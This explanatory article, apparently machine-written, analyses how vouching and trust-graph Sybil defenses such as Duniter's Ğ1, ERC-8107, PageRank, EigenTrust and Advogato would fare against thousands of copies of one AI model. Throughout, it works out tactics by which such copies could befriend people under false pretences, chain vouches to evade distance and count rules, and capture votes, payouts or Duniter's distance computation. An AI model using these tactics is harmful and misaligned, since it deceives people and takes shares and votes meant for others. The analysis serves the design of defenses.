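# Can vouching and social-graph Sybil defenses withstand AI copies that vouch for each other?

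## Fake identities, vouching and the trust graph

In a Sybil attack, one actor uses many identities in a system to gain influence meant for many actors. The attack threatens any system that treats each identity as a separate actor, such as online votes, product ratings, backup networks that spread files over strangers' computers, and funds that pay every member the same amount. One family of defenses asks members to vouch for each other and then examines the pattern of vouches. These defenses were designed against human attackers, who could invent any number of names but had a limited number of real friends. That limit may not hold for AI models, because an operator can run many copies of one model at once, and each copy can have its own account, memory and contacts.

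Suppose a fund divides $110,000 equally among its members and lets them vote on its rules. A thousand people join, and so do 10,000 copies of one AI model, all run by the same operator. Each person receives $10 instead of the $110 they would have received without the copies. The operator receives $100,000, and the copies cast ten of every eleven votes.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (programs that use an AI model to act on their own), already had a lopsided ratio of this sort in early 2026. It had 1.5 million registered agents but only 17,000 human owners, or one owner for every 88 agents, according to *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz's account of how it got into the site's database. Wiz also found that a simple loop could register millions more agents. Someone who openly runs several agents isn't necessarily attacking anything, so the ratio is better evidence of easy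 registration than of fraud.

### Douceur's result

The standard result comes from *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which examines how a computer on a network could determine whether two identities belong to different parties. The computer can rely on a trusted agency, on its own tests, or on vouching by identities it has already accepted. Douceur proved that without a trusted agency, one party can always pass for several, except under conditions that no large open network is likely to meet.

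The computer's own tests can only measure resources. For example, it might give every identity a puzzle that takes a minute of computing. An attacker with fifty times the computing power of the weakest legitimate member can then pass for fifty members, even when everyone takes the test at the same moment. If identities take it one after another, the attacker can keep solving puzzles under new names without limit.

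Vouches from other members are no more reliable. Suppose the fund admits anyone who has vouches from ten accepted members. Once ten copies are in, they can vouch for the other 9,990. Even an attacker with a single weak machine can exploit the rule if honest members check identities at different times. The attacker shows one identity to the first ten members, a second identity to the next ten, and so on. With 1,000 honest members, the attacker can get ten vouches for each of 100 identities.

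Douceur listed three conditions for blocking Sybil attacks: all parties have nearly equal resources, everyone checks every identity at the same time, and the number of vouches required exceeds the number of bad actors in the whole system. The proof applies to parties who start out as strangers, so it doesn't cover a defense that has other reliable information about them.

### Why puzzles, phone checks and fees fall short

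Many systems settle for making each identity cost something. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Identity Creation*, point out that users usually pay this cost once but can exert influence repeatedly. An account that costs K to open and lasts for T rounds of voting costs K/T per round, which approaches zero as T grows.

The starting price is low anyway. Many sites send a code to a phone number before they open an account, and a grey market sells ways past that check. The average price in the year to July 2025 was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. At the American price, 10,000 accounts come to $2,600, against a payout of $100,000 from the fund. At the Japanese price they come to $49,300 and still pay. (The goods are uneven: when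 the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one big provider's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's over 90%.)

CAPTCHAs, the visual tests meant to block programs and let people through, have weakened too. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. On uncluttered pages, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 90% of them and the weakest passed about 9%. Success rates fell on busier pages, and fell again when the test also examined how the model had moved and clicked. But stronger models have come out since, and an attacker who is allowed to retry can tolerate many failures.

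Requiring every identity to do new computational work in each period deals with the K/T problem but not with unequal hardware. Maleki and colleagues calculate that if the work is an ordinary guess-and-check puzzle, an attacker facing 10,000 honest participants with one device each can hold 26% of the active identities with one graphics processor and 78% with ten. Their own scheme uses a computation whose steps must run one after another, so extra hardware can't shorten it, and gives all identities the same deadline. An attacker then needs 1,000 processor cores to reach 41%.

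That is a large improvement, but the scheme limits identities per processor, and processors are easy to rent. On the same assumptions about speed, about 1,400 cores would keep all 10,000 copies in the fund active. Maleki and colleagues put the processor time at under a cent per identity per month, so all the copies together would cost less than $100 a month. They offer the scheme as a complement to checks on who may join.

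The fund could set any fee, but honest members would have to pay it too. Copies will keep joining until a share, including an honest member's, is worth no more than the fee. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) sets out the usual general form of this argument. Honest members must spend some constant fraction of what the attacker spends, and the attacker will spend up to the value of the prize. Honest members must also do this every time the prize is at stake, while the attacker can save up for a single occasion, so they soon spend more on the defense than the prize is worth.

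If the fund wants only people, an authority that checks passports would solve its problem. *SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) concedes this but objects that users around the world may not agree on whom to trust, that the authority becomes a single point of failure, and that requiring documents or money scares people off. Proofs of personhood also can't help count AI agents in a system that means to admit them. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that these proofs tie uniqueness to a body or a human social circle, and an agent has no body and costs almost nothing to duplicate.

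### The trust graph

Vouching defenses use information about who knows whom, which Douceur's strangers lacked. A vouch is a recorded statement by one identity that it trusts another or believes it to be a separate participant. A trust graph shows each identity as a dot, called a node, and each vouch as a line, called an edge.

In a small example, five people, Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Ella, have eight vouches among them. One operator runs four copies of an AI model, and each copy has exchanged vouches with the other three, which makes six more edges. Ella has chatted with one of the copies for months, thinks it is a person, and exchanges vouches with it. The five people form the honest region of this graph, and the four copies, all Sybil identities, form the Sybil region. Any edge between the two regions is called an attack edge. The number of attack edges is usually written as g, and here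 g is 1 because the only one is between Ella and the copy she vouched for.

The edges in this picture differ in what they cost:

- **Person to person.** These take time and acquaintance. Yu and colleagues have in mind colleagues or relatives who trust each other not to cheat the system.
- **Copy to copy.** These are free, since the operator controls both ends and can create them with a script.
- **Copy to person.** These need a human being to say yes. The share of requests that people accept is the acceptance rate, p. If the copies send 1,000 requests and p is 0.05, they win 50 attack edges.

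Field evidence shows that an operator can cheaply endorse its own AI agents. ERC-8004, a blockchain standard under which AI agents register and collect reviews, stops an operator from reviewing an agent through the blockchain identity that owns it. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that the operator can fund a fresh wallet and post the review from there. After the study removed the feedback it flagged as Sybil, many agents had no valid reviews left.

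Defenses built on the graph therefore depend on the copy-to-person edges. Ella's correspondent can bring in a million more copies, and the operator can add any number of vouches among them, but Ella's edge is still the only one connecting them to a person. SybilGuard enforces this with a secret key for each pair of friends. If the copy shares its key with other copies, every message they send with it still counts as coming over Ella's edge.

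SybilGuard and its successor SybilLimit use the scarcity of attack edges to limit how many Sybil identities an honest member will accept. This is a more modest aim than excluding them all, but it is enough for many purposes. If 100 copies joined the 1,000 people in the fund, they would hold 9% of the votes instead of 91%.

The graph's structure alone doesn't show which region is honest and which is Sybil. *SoK*, by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, analyzes an attack in which the Sybil region is an exact replica of the honest one. A defense therefore needs a seed, an identity trusted from the start, from which it can work outward. In SybilGuard, each honest member acts as its own seed.

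### Random walks, mixing and conductance

Many of these defenses explore the graph outward by random walk, which works like a letter that each holder passes to a randomly chosen friend. After two or three hand-offs, the letter is probably still close to its writer, but after enough of them, knowing who holds it gives almost no clue to who wrote it. The number of hand-offs this takes is the graph's mixing time. A graph is fast mixing if this number grows only as the logarithm of the number of members, so a network of a million people needs roughly twice as many hand-offs as a network of a thousand.

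Conductance measures how easily the letter gets out of a group. For a group S,

$$\varphi(S) = \frac{\text{number of edges that leave } S}{\text{sum, over the members of } S, \text{ of the edges each one has}}$$

In the small example, each of the four copies has an edge to the other three, and one also has an edge to Ella, so their edge counts add up to 13. Only the edge to Ella leaves the group, so the group's conductance is 1/13, and a letter passed among the copies gets out on about one hand-off in thirteen. The conductance of a whole graph is the lowest conductance of any group whose edge counts add up to no more than half the graph's total. A graph with low conductance has a sparse cut, which is a few edges whose removal would split off a large part of the graph.

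Suppose that each of the fund's 1,000 people has 20 friends among the others, and that the copies have won 50 attack edges. The conductance of the people as a group is 50/20,050, about one in 400. A letter that starts with a random person and changes hands 30 times has less than an 8% chance of reaching a copy. That chance doesn't depend on the number of copies, so it would be the same with ten million. With 5,000 attack edges, one hand-off in five would leave the honest region, and the letter would almost certainly reach a copy.

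The guarantees of random-walk defenses require few links between the Sybil region and real people (a sparse cut), and walks that spread quickly among the real people (fast mixing). If people live in tight circles with few ties between them, a walk from one circle can't be used to distinguish another circle of people from a region full of copies. Alvisi and colleagues cite studies that cast doubt on both conditions. Real social networks look like loosely joined communities, and users accept fake friends more readily than the designers expected.

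### What copies might do that human attackers could not

Douceur's paper opens with Judith Donath's remark that a person can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Time and energy limited a human attacker, but AI copies work in parallel, so they aren't limited by one person's working day.

They can vouch for each other. This ruins any rule that merely counts vouches, but it leaves g where it was.

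Copies can also try to befriend people at scale, which raises g directly. In 2008, Yu and colleagues considered a human attacker who makes real friends in large numbers, and judged this "quite difficult to do on a large scale". Much of the case for these defenses depends on whether that judgment also holds for copies.

Finally, copies can build trust histories, the records of age, past conduct and past dealings by which an identity earns trust. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a hypothetical agent that registers many identities. These vouch for one another and build clean records, until a stranger who looks the agent up finds what seems to be a popular and well-reviewed partner. Good records have always been open to this kind of abuse. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a member stores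 someone's backup faithfully and then throws it away, which does far more harm than the storage did good. Copies shorten the time it takes to prepare many such identities, since 10,000 of them can each build a one-year record in the same year.

The words "honest" and "attack" come from the literature on human cheats and reflect its assumptions. Douceur wrote of "correct" and "faulty" parties, meaning those that follow the protocol and those that may not, and remarked that "honest" and "deceptive" might suit better. Yu and colleagues define an honest user as a human being with one identity, so no copy can belong to the honest region, however truthful it is and however faithfully it keeps its agreements. The labels mark positions in a graph and don't settle whether a copy with its own memory and commitments could be a participant in its own right, which is a question about its moral and political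 standing.

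## Vouching rules that count signatures and distance

The simplest vouching defenses count vouches instead of using random walks. A newcomer must collect a set number, and some systems also set a maximum distance, counted in edges, from members who are already trusted. A count alone can't stop AI copies, so much depends on the other limits these systems add.

### The OpenPGP web of trust

OpenPGP, a standard for encrypting and signing messages, has relied on vouching for more than 25 years. Its users need to know that a key labeled "Ben" is Ben's, because an impostor can read anything they encrypt with the impostor's key. People who have checked Ben's key can sign it, and other users' software counts the signatures.

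OpenPGP software separates a key's validity from owner trust, as Bryan (2025) explains in *ERC-8107*, a proposed standard for AI agents that borrows from OpenPGP. A key is valid if it belongs to the person named on it. Owner trust is how far a user relies on signatures made by a key's holder, and each user sets it privately. The software accepts a key as valid for a user once it has one signature from someone that user trusts fully, or enough signatures from people the user trusts marginally. GnuPG, a common OpenPGP program, requires three marginal signatures by default.

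Suppose Ana trusts Chloe fully and trusts Ben, Dev and Ella marginally. A stranger's key is valid for Ana if Chloe signs it, or if Ben, Dev and Ella all do. Ten thousand AI copies can sign the same key without affecting Ana, because she has given none of them owner trust. If Ella decides to trust her chat companion fully, every key it signs becomes valid, but only for her.

Private judgement protects OpenPGP users well, but it produces no common list of members. OpenPGP also doesn't try to count people. One person can hold ten keys under ten names, and an AI copy's key is valid if it belongs to that copy. A fund that pays each member once needs a common list, so its members have to rely on each other's vouches.

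### What a rule of three vouches allows

Suppose the fund admits anyone with vouches from three members and has no other rule. An operator persuades human members to give nine vouches, three to each of three copies. Those three copies can then admit all the others without any more human vouches.

A careful operator needs only six vouches from people. The first copy gets three vouches from people, the second gets two from people and one from the first copy, and the third gets one from a person and two from copies. Isenmann (2025), in *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies*, describes this tactic for a rule of five vouches. If the fund raised its requirement to ten, the same tactic would take 55 human vouches. The operator would still have to gather those only once, while every honest newcomer would have to find ten members willing to vouch.

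The fund could slow the copies by letting each member vouch only once a week. A new member needs three vouches, so a group that vouches only for its own grows by up to a third per week. Three copies can add only one in the first week, but they number 38 after ten weeks, 656 after twenty and 11,628 after thirty. With one vouch a fortnight, the group would reach the same sizes in twice the time.

A cap on the total number of vouches per member usually doesn't limit the number of copies. If each newcomer needs three vouches, a cap of three lets a chain of copies go on forever, with each copy vouching for the next three. A cap of two would stop the chain, because each newcomer would use up three vouches and add only two, but it would stop the honest community from growing for the same reason. Any cap that lets honest members keep admitting each other also lets copies do so.

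Now suppose that every member must be within a set number of steps of the fund's founders, and that the first three copies have one step to spare. The newcomers they admit are at the limit, so a copy vouched for only by those newcomers would be too far from the founders. Each further copy therefore needs at least one vouch from the original three, who can give three a week between them. After thirty weeks there are 85 copies instead of 11,628. The number can still grow without limit because the original three can keep vouching indefinitely.

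So the weekly limit and the distance limit each affect only speed, and a workable cap doesn't bound the number of copies either. A ceiling appears when the cap and the distance limit apply together. If each member may give 100 vouches, the original three have 300 to give, and no more than 300 copies can fit into the one remaining step. Isenmann proved the general bound. If attackers have *c* unused vouches between them, newcomers need *δ* vouches and nobody may give more than *Δ*, then the number of copies within *k* steps of the attackers is at most

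$$c\,\frac{(\Delta-\delta+1)^k-1}{\Delta-\delta}$$

With *c* = 300, *δ* = 3 and *Δ* = 100, the ceiling is 300 copies for one step, 29,700 for two and 2.9 million for three. Its height depends mostly on how close to the founders the first copies manage to get. (Expiry can stand in for the cap. If vouches lapse after two years and members give one a week, nobody has more than about 104 in force at a time.)

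How much revocation helps also depends on the other rules. Suppose the people who gave the nine vouches realize their mistake and withdraw them. If the rule only counts vouches, the withdrawal removes no copies once there are four, because each can hold vouches from the other three. If the rule limits distance from the founders, every copy fails the next check, however many there are, because no path now leads from the founders to any of them. Expelling copies one by one is much less effective. If the group grows by a third each week, people would have to find and expel a quarter of the copies every week to keep the number steady.

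### Duniter and the Ğ1

The Ğ1 (pronounced "June") combines all of these limits. It is a currency that runs on software called Duniter and creates new money every day in equal shares for its members, so a second identity brings a second income. It began in France in 2017 with 59 members and had 8,449 by September 2023, according to Duniter's *Web of trust*. In place of "vouch" it uses "certification", and its licence allows members to certify only people they know well enough. Duniter's *Deep-dive into the Web of Trust* sets out the main rules:

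- A newcomer needs certifications from five members. Anyone who falls below five loses membership.
- A member may issue one certification every five days and have at most 100 in force.
- Certifications lapse after two years. Memberships lapse after one year unless the member renews.
- At entry and at each renewal, at least 80% of the "referent" members must be able to reach the person in five steps or fewer, following certifications from giver to receiver. A referent member is one who has given and received at least *N*^(1/5) certifications, where *N* is the number of members. With 8,449 members, that means seven of each.

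The currency moved to a new version of the software in March 2026, according to Duniter's *The Ğ1 currency*. *GTest Paramètres*, a developers' discussion of the new version's settings, lists the same values for the number of certifications, the cap and the distance rule.

Duniter's developers wanted to slow a Sybil region's growth enough for members to notice and isolate it, and to keep its effect on the currency negligible. They did not aim to make fraud impossible, and they left small frauds for the community to deal with.

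The five-day wait wouldn't achieve this alone. Five copies that certified new copies at every opportunity would grow to 9,889 in 220 days, more than the entire membership in 2023, before any had to renew. Duniter suggests letting the certifications that attackers first won from people lapse, but that can take up to two years. The distance rule therefore has to provide most of the protection.

The distance rule limits copies more when the attackers are farther from the referent members. If 80% of the referents can reach the attackers only in four steps, copies have one step left, and if they can do it in three, copies have two. Duniter's formula for the largest Sybil region assumes that every copy gets all five certifications from the previous layer of copies, so each layer can be 20 times as large as the last (100 certifications per copy divided by five). With Isenmann's tactic, a copy needs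 only one certification from the previous layer to stay within range and can get the other four from copies in its own layer, so each layer can be about 96 times as large as the last.

| Steps left for copies | Duniter's formula | Isenmann's tactic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 490 |
| 2 | 1,995 | 47,530 |
| 3 | 39,995 | about 4.6 million |

These figures are for five attackers who have not yet certified anyone and are all equally close to the referent members. Isenmann's figure for the worst possible case under the Ğ1's settings is about 20 billion copies.

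Isenmann nevertheless argues that the rules can hold in a community of thousands. The worst case requires every referent member to have certified every attacker, but a person can maintain only about 150 stable relationships. For a more realistic estimate, Isenmann drew 100,000 random groups of five attackers from the Ğ1 graph of April 2020, which had 2,590 members. Each group certified as many copies as it could. Every five copies then certified another hundred, and so on until the distance rule stopped them. A typical group got about 100 copies in, and a few groups reached about 1,500.

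A hundred false members among 2,590 would be a nuisance and fifteen hundred would be a disaster, but neither figure is an upper limit. The simulation used a tactic that Isenmann calls inefficient, in which the copies spread into separate branches and soon end up far from most referent members. Nobody ran the better tactic on the real graph, and real attackers could choose their positions rather than take random ones. The simulation also left out the five-day wait, which would have slowed the attack, and the removal of members who fail the distance rule.

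Isenmann suspects that removal would help the attackers, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose copies become referent members and certify no people. Once there are more than a quarter as many copies as human referents, humans make up less than 80% of all referents, and no person can pass the distance rule at renewal, however well connected. Duniter's developers set the threshold at 80% instead of 100% because they foresaw this kind of lockout.

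The figure of 150 relationships is the weakest part of the reply when the attackers are AI copies, because it limits one person and the distance rule doesn't require any one attacker to know everybody. A newcomer starts out close to everyone its certifiers are close to, since any path to a certifier continues to the newcomer. If five copies each spend a year among a different circle of members, the next copy they certify starts out close to all five circles. Five hundred copies could cover the whole membership with a few dozen friendships each.

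The licence is a better obstacle to AI copies. Duniter describes a certification as an assessment of trust in real life, and a copy that members know only online couldn't honestly earn one. However, the graph rules can't check whether members apply this standard.

In the new software, volunteers among the members who write blocks compute the distances, because the job is too heavy for the blockchain, and the system uses the median of their results, according to Duniter's *Distance rule evaluation*. If AI copies made up a majority of those volunteers, they could make anyone pass the distance rule. The system has also had a flaw that allowed the revocation of Ğ1 identities without their owners' consent, and developers on the Duniter forum discussed an urgent fix in October 2026.

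### Proof of Humanity and BrightID

Some systems rely less on vouching. Proof of Humanity, a register of people on the Ethereum blockchain that opened in 2021, required a vouch from only one registered member. Under that rule, the first AI copy to get in can vouch for the second, the second for the third, and so on. But applicants also had to post a deposit and a video of themselves, and anyone could challenge an entry before a jury and win money if the challenge succeeded. The protection therefore depended on whether a challenger would spot a synthetic face, or the same face under two names.

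BrightID asked its users to record connections with people they knew or had met on a video call. Each application that used BrightID chose for itself which tests of the resulting graph to accept, and some of those tests worked outward from trusted seeds.

### ERC-8107 and the single path

ERC-8107 dates from December 2025 and is under review as an Ethereum standard. It is for AI agents that have to decide which other agents to let into joint transactions. Each agent is identified by an ENS name, a readable blockchain name such as alice.eth, and can endorse other agents at a marginal or full level.

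Whoever coordinates a type of transaction sets up a gate for it by choosing a gatekeeper (the seed), a minimum level of trust, and a maximum path length of up to ten steps. The defaults are marginal trust and five steps. A newcomer needs only one valid path of endorsements leading from the gatekeeper to them. A program on the blockchain checks that every endorsement on the path is in force and meets the minimum level of trust.

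ERC-8107 is looser than OpenPGP in two ways. GnuPG requires three marginal signatures by default, while ERC-8107 accepts a chain of single marginal endorsements. OpenPGP users also decide separately whether a key is genuine and whether its owner is a good judge of other people's keys, but ERC-8107 uses a single trust level for both. An agent endorsed as a reliable trading partner can therefore bring in others.

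The standard limits distance but doesn't cap the number of endorsements. In the fund example, a copy within four steps of the gatekeeper can directly endorse 10,000 others, giving each a valid path of five steps or fewer. The operator still has to pay for the names and the blockchain transactions, but needs only one endorsement from outside the group of copies.

Bryan considers Sybil attacks the main threat to webs of trust and offers several countermeasures. A gate can require that the path run through an "anchor", an established name such as an auditor's. Combined with a path limit of two, this caps the number of copies that can get in, because an anchor must endorse each one directly. The default limit of five removes that cap, since a copy with an anchor's endorsement can endorse the rest. An application can also require several independent paths. If it requires three, the operator needs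 three copies with separate routes to the gatekeeper, and those three can then endorse all the others, just as they could under the rule of three vouches. Schemes that limit how much trust can flow out of a seed try to prevent this.

Revocation is the strongest part of the design. A gatekeeper can withdraw an endorsement, which removes a single edge, or deny an agent, which invalidates every path through that agent no matter who else endorses it. If 10,000 copies were admitted through paths that all run through one copy, denying that copy shuts out all of them at the next check. An operator can prepare for this by routing the paths through several copies. Denial also applies only to a name, not to the account behind it. If agent.eth and backup.eth point to the same account and both have endorsements, the account can return under the second name after a gatekeeper denies the first.

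### Vouch and the maintained list

The software developer Mitchell Hashimoto released a tool called Vouch in February 2026, in response to what Willison (2026) called a "deluge of worthless AI-generated" code contributions to open-source projects. Writing as mitchellh in the tool's repository, *Vouch*, Hashimoto explains that understanding a project and writing a plausible change used to take enough effort to keep most unqualified people away, and that AI tools have removed the need for that effort.

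A project that uses Vouch keeps a text file of approved accounts. On GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code, a collaborator with the right to edit the project can add someone by writing "vouch" in a comment, or block someone by writing "denounce". The project can automatically close any proposed code change from an account that isn't on the list. A later release added the option of a second file that names who may vouch. Mitchell Hashimoto, who develops Vouch, describes it as experimental and says that Ghostty, a terminal program, uses it.

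An approved account can contribute code, but it can't approve anyone else unless the project gives it that power, so one approved copy doesn't help the next get in. Ten thousand copies would need ten thousand decisions by people with the right to vouch, which is a stricter limit than any distance rule provides. This approach suits a software project whose maintainers read the contributions anyway. In a currency like the Ğ1, it would require a small group to know every one of several thousand members.

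A vouch in this system means only that someone with authority in the project thinks the account should be allowed to take part, not that the account belongs to a separate person. If one operator runs two accounts and both send in good work, a maintainer can approve both without breaking any rule.

Projects can also choose to read each other's lists, so that an account approved in one is approved in others. Hashimoto hopes this will grow into a larger web of trust. Copies still can't approve one another, but an account that one lenient maintainer approves now gets into every project that relies on that maintainer's list. A project that reads ten lists is only as strict as the most lenient of them. Denouncements spread the same way, so maintainers can warn each other quickly once somebody has noticed a problem.

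## Trust that flows from chosen starting points

The Ğ1's rules either accept an identity or reject it. Other systems use the whole trust graph to compute a score for every identity, and members use the scores to decide whose files to download or whose reviews to believe. AI copies can vouch for each other in these systems too, but this raises their scores only under some scoring methods. Whether it does depends largely on whether the calculation starts from members whom somebody has chosen to trust.

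### Why a calculation that ignores names fails

A scoring rule is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of vouches and not on anyone's name, so if Ana and Ben traded places in the graph, they would trade scores too. Such a rule seems fair and avoids arguments about who deserves special trust. A rule is Sybil-proof if nobody can use extra identities to catch up with a member who previously ranked higher. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric rule is Sybil-proof, except the useless one that gives everybody the same score.

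The proof uses a twin of the whole graph. Suppose the fund has 1,000 people and one copy, and the copy ranks below Ana. The operator creates 1,000 more copies, one as a twin of each person, and has the twins reproduce every vouch between the people. If Ben vouches for Ana, Ben's twin vouches for Ana's twin. The original copy links the two halves. If Ella vouches for it, so does her twin, and if it vouches for Ben, it also vouches for Ben's twin.

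Swapping every person with their twin leaves the graph's structure unchanged, so a symmetric rule has to give Ana and her twin the same score. The twin belongs to the operator, so one of the operator's identities now scores as high as Ana. Tang (2008) sketches this proof on a four-node graph in *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems*.

The operator needs only a map of the graph and an identity for each member, with no new vouch from any person. Limiting the number of extra identities doesn't protect symmetric rules, because the theorem still holds if an attacker may add only one, according to Loiseau (2016) in *Network Economics*.

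However, the theorem doesn't measure how much an attacker gains. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, call the theorem's standard "very strong", because a rule fails if anyone can improve their rank at all. Even a rule that let copies gain only one place in a thousand would fail, although few people would object to so small a gain.

### What one extra copy does to PageRank

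PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, is symmetric, and the gain can be large. In its random walk, the letter follows vouches, but at each hand-off it has a 15% chance, in the usual setting, of going to a random member instead. A member's score is the share of time the letter spends with them.

Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Ella all vouch for each other, and Ella and a copy also vouch for each other. The copy has the lowest score, 6.4%. The operator then adds a second copy, and the two copies vouch only for each other. The middle column of the table gives the result.

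| | One copy, which vouches for Ella | Two copies, which vouch only for each other | The same two copies, but every restart goes to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 17.7% | 11.5% | 26.5% |
| Ben, Chloe, Dev (each) | 17.7% | 11.5% | 14.1% |
| Ella | 23.0% | 11.9% | 14.6% |
| First copy | 6.4% | 21.6% | 9.0% |
| Second copy | – | 20.5% | 7.6% |

The first copy has risen from last place to first, and the second copy, which no person has ever vouched for, is now second. A letter that reaches the pair goes back and forth between them until a restart takes it away. The first copy's score is now 3.4 times what it was, in line with Hopcroft and Sheldon's remark that this trick can often multiply a web page's score by three or four.

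The second copy also adds one more place where the letter can restart. With 10,000 copies in the graph, 99.95% of restarts would land on a copy, and the five people's combined score would be close to zero.

### Restarting at a seed

The obvious remedy is to restart the letter from chosen starting points rather than at random. EigenTrust, a scheme for file-sharing networks, computes scores much as PageRank does, using the ratings that computers give each other after a transfer. It adds a set of pre-trusted peers. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) describes these peers as a means of breaking up malicious groups.

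In the last column of the table, every restart goes to Ana, who is now the seed. The two copies still gain from vouching for each other, since the first copy would score only 3.3% if it were alone and vouched for Ella. But their combined score is 16.6%, and even ten thousand copies couldn't raise it, because it is the chance that a letter from Ana gets past Ella to a copy before the next restart, and vouches among copies don't affect that chance. Prost accordingly lists EigenTrust's tolerance of Sybil identities as limited by the pre-trusted peers, but does not list EigenTrust as Sybil-proof.

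Hopcroft and Sheldon remove the remaining gain by changing what the score measures. They ignore how long the letter stays with a member and ask only how likely it is to arrive before a restart. The first copy then scores 16.6% whatever it does, because its own vouches matter only after the letter has arrived. (Alvisi and colleagues build on a related method, personalised PageRank, to draw up white-lists of trustworthy members.)

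The copies behind the first one can still gain scores from it. Hopcroft and Sheldon bound a member's total influence at the member's own score divided by the restart probability. Here that is 16.6% / 0.15, or about 110%. If the fund admitted everyone with a score of at least 5%, at most 22 further copies could qualify. The same bound also limits how many people the fund can admit through any one member.

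With random restarts, the method loses much of this protection, because the operator can link every copy to one chosen account. Each restart that lands on a copy then helps raise that account's score.

### Why a good score for each member isn't enough

Trust can also flow from a seed like water through pipes. Each edge has a capacity, and the maximum flow to a member is the most that can reach them without exceeding any edge's capacity. Every route from an honest seed to a copy crosses an attack edge, so if there are ten attack edges of capacity one, no copy can receive more than ten units, however many times the copies vouch for each other.

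Loiseau notes that extra identities can't raise an attacker's maximum-flow score, although they may still improve the attacker's rank. An attacker can stop passing flow to someone else, who may then drop below the attacker. PathRank, which ranks members by their distance from the seed, prevents gains in both score and rank because a new copy can't be closer to the seed than the copies it depends on.

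Neither guarantee limits how many copies can score well. Ten thousand copies can all be one step behind the first and have the same PathRank. If the system calculates each member's flow separately, the same ten units can also count toward every copy's maximum-flow score, so a fund that admitted everyone with a score of ten would admit them all.

*Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (Levien, 2004) shows that every method that judges members one at a time has this weakness. The nine vouches that defeated the fund's rule of three put three copies in the same position as three people who have vouched for Dev. Every further copy that those copies vouch for then looks just like Dev, so a method that accepts Dev has to accept it as well. Methods based on maximum flow already come about as close to this limit as any method can, so Levien instead judged all the members in one calculation.

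### Advogato

Levien used this idea in Advogato, a website for free-software developers that opened in November 1999. Members certified each other, and the software used the certifications to decide who could post articles.

Each member has a capacity that depends on their distance from the seed, with the largest capacities closest to it. One unit of the flow reaching a member counts toward their own admission and goes to a common drain, which Levien calls the supersink. The rest can flow on to people the member has certified. The software finds the largest total flow from the seed to the drain and admits every member whose own unit gets there. Each unit can admit only one member, so copies have to compete for the same supply.

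In Levien's illustration, a member with a capacity of nine certifies one with a capacity of three. If these are Ana and Ella, Ana uses one unit and can pass on eight, while Ella uses one and can pass on two. If Ella vouches for her chat companion, at most two copies can get in through her, whether the operator runs two or two million. In general, the number of copies admitted is at most

$$\sum_{i}(c_i-1)$$

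where the sum runs over the people who have vouched for copies and *c* is each person's capacity.

The limit applies to Ella rather than to each of her vouches, so it makes no difference whether she vouches for one copy or fifty. Levien distinguishes attacks that trick someone into a single vouch from attacks that take over someone's power to vouch, and finds that limits on people resist attack better than limits on individual vouches. A person who vouches for every account an AI companion recommends has in effect handed over that power.

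Suppose ten people in the fund vouch for copies, and each has one unit to pass on. At most ten copies can get in, and they would hold 10 of 1,010 votes, or about 1%. That limit is the same whether ten copies or ten thousand are trying to get in.

The victims' position in the graph can matter as much as their number. If the same ten people were next to the seed and had a capacity of 100 each, up to 990 copies could get in. Levien finds that attackers who choose their victims usually do considerably more damage than those whose victims are random. An operator with a map of the graph would therefore have its copies befriend people near the seed.

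Copies can also take places from people. If Ella has two units to pass on and vouches for a copy and two human newcomers who know nobody else, one of the three has to stay out, and nothing in the calculation favours the humans. Levien accepts that new certifications can push out existing members, although they never reduce the total number admitted.

After about 18 months, Advogato had more than 1,000 active members and very little spam or trolling. Levien calls this "strong anecdotal evidence" that the method works. But attackers stood to gain a chance to post on a message board for programmers, which is a much weaker incentive than cash from a fund.

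### SumUp

SumUp applies the same principle to votes on online content. Tran, Min and colleagues (2009), in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, designed it for sites that rank articles or videos by popularity. They assume a central party that holds both the votes and the social graph.

Votes flow along trust edges towards a chosen member, the vote collector. If every edge could carry only one vote, a collector with 20 friends could never receive more than 20 votes, even if a thousand people had voted. SumUp raises the limit on edges near the collector by distributing tickets outward from the collector, each of which lets an edge carry one more vote. With 500 tickets, the collector's 20 edges would get 25 each and could carry 520 votes in total. Edges too far out to receive tickets can carry only one vote each. SumUp adjusts the number of tickets to the number of people who seem to be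 voting.

Ten attack edges in the outer region can deliver at most ten false votes. An attack edge close to the collector can deliver more, so Tran and colleagues guarantee only "with high probability" that false votes won't outnumber attack edges. That guarantee applies to attackers whose links fall more or less at random. Copies that knew who the collector was could seek out the collector's friends, so a site would be safer keeping the collector secret or changing it often. SumUp can also use feedback on past votes to reduce the influence of attackers who keep misbehaving.

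### Small sets that cut a suspect off

Vincent Conitzer and co-authors proposed a stricter test in *False-name-proofness in Social Networks* (2010). A voting or payment scheme is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part under extra names. Earlier research had mostly found that useful schemes can't achieve this when they rely only on what participants report. The paper also uses the social network, and excludes anyone who could be cut off from the trusted nodes by removing a small set of other nodes.

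For a limit of *k*, a node stays out if removing some *k* or fewer other untrusted nodes would break every path between it and the trusted nodes. Equivalently, by Menger's theorem in graph theory, a node with no direct link to a trusted node gets in only if at least *k* + 1 paths reach it from trusted nodes and no other untrusted node lies on more than one of those paths.

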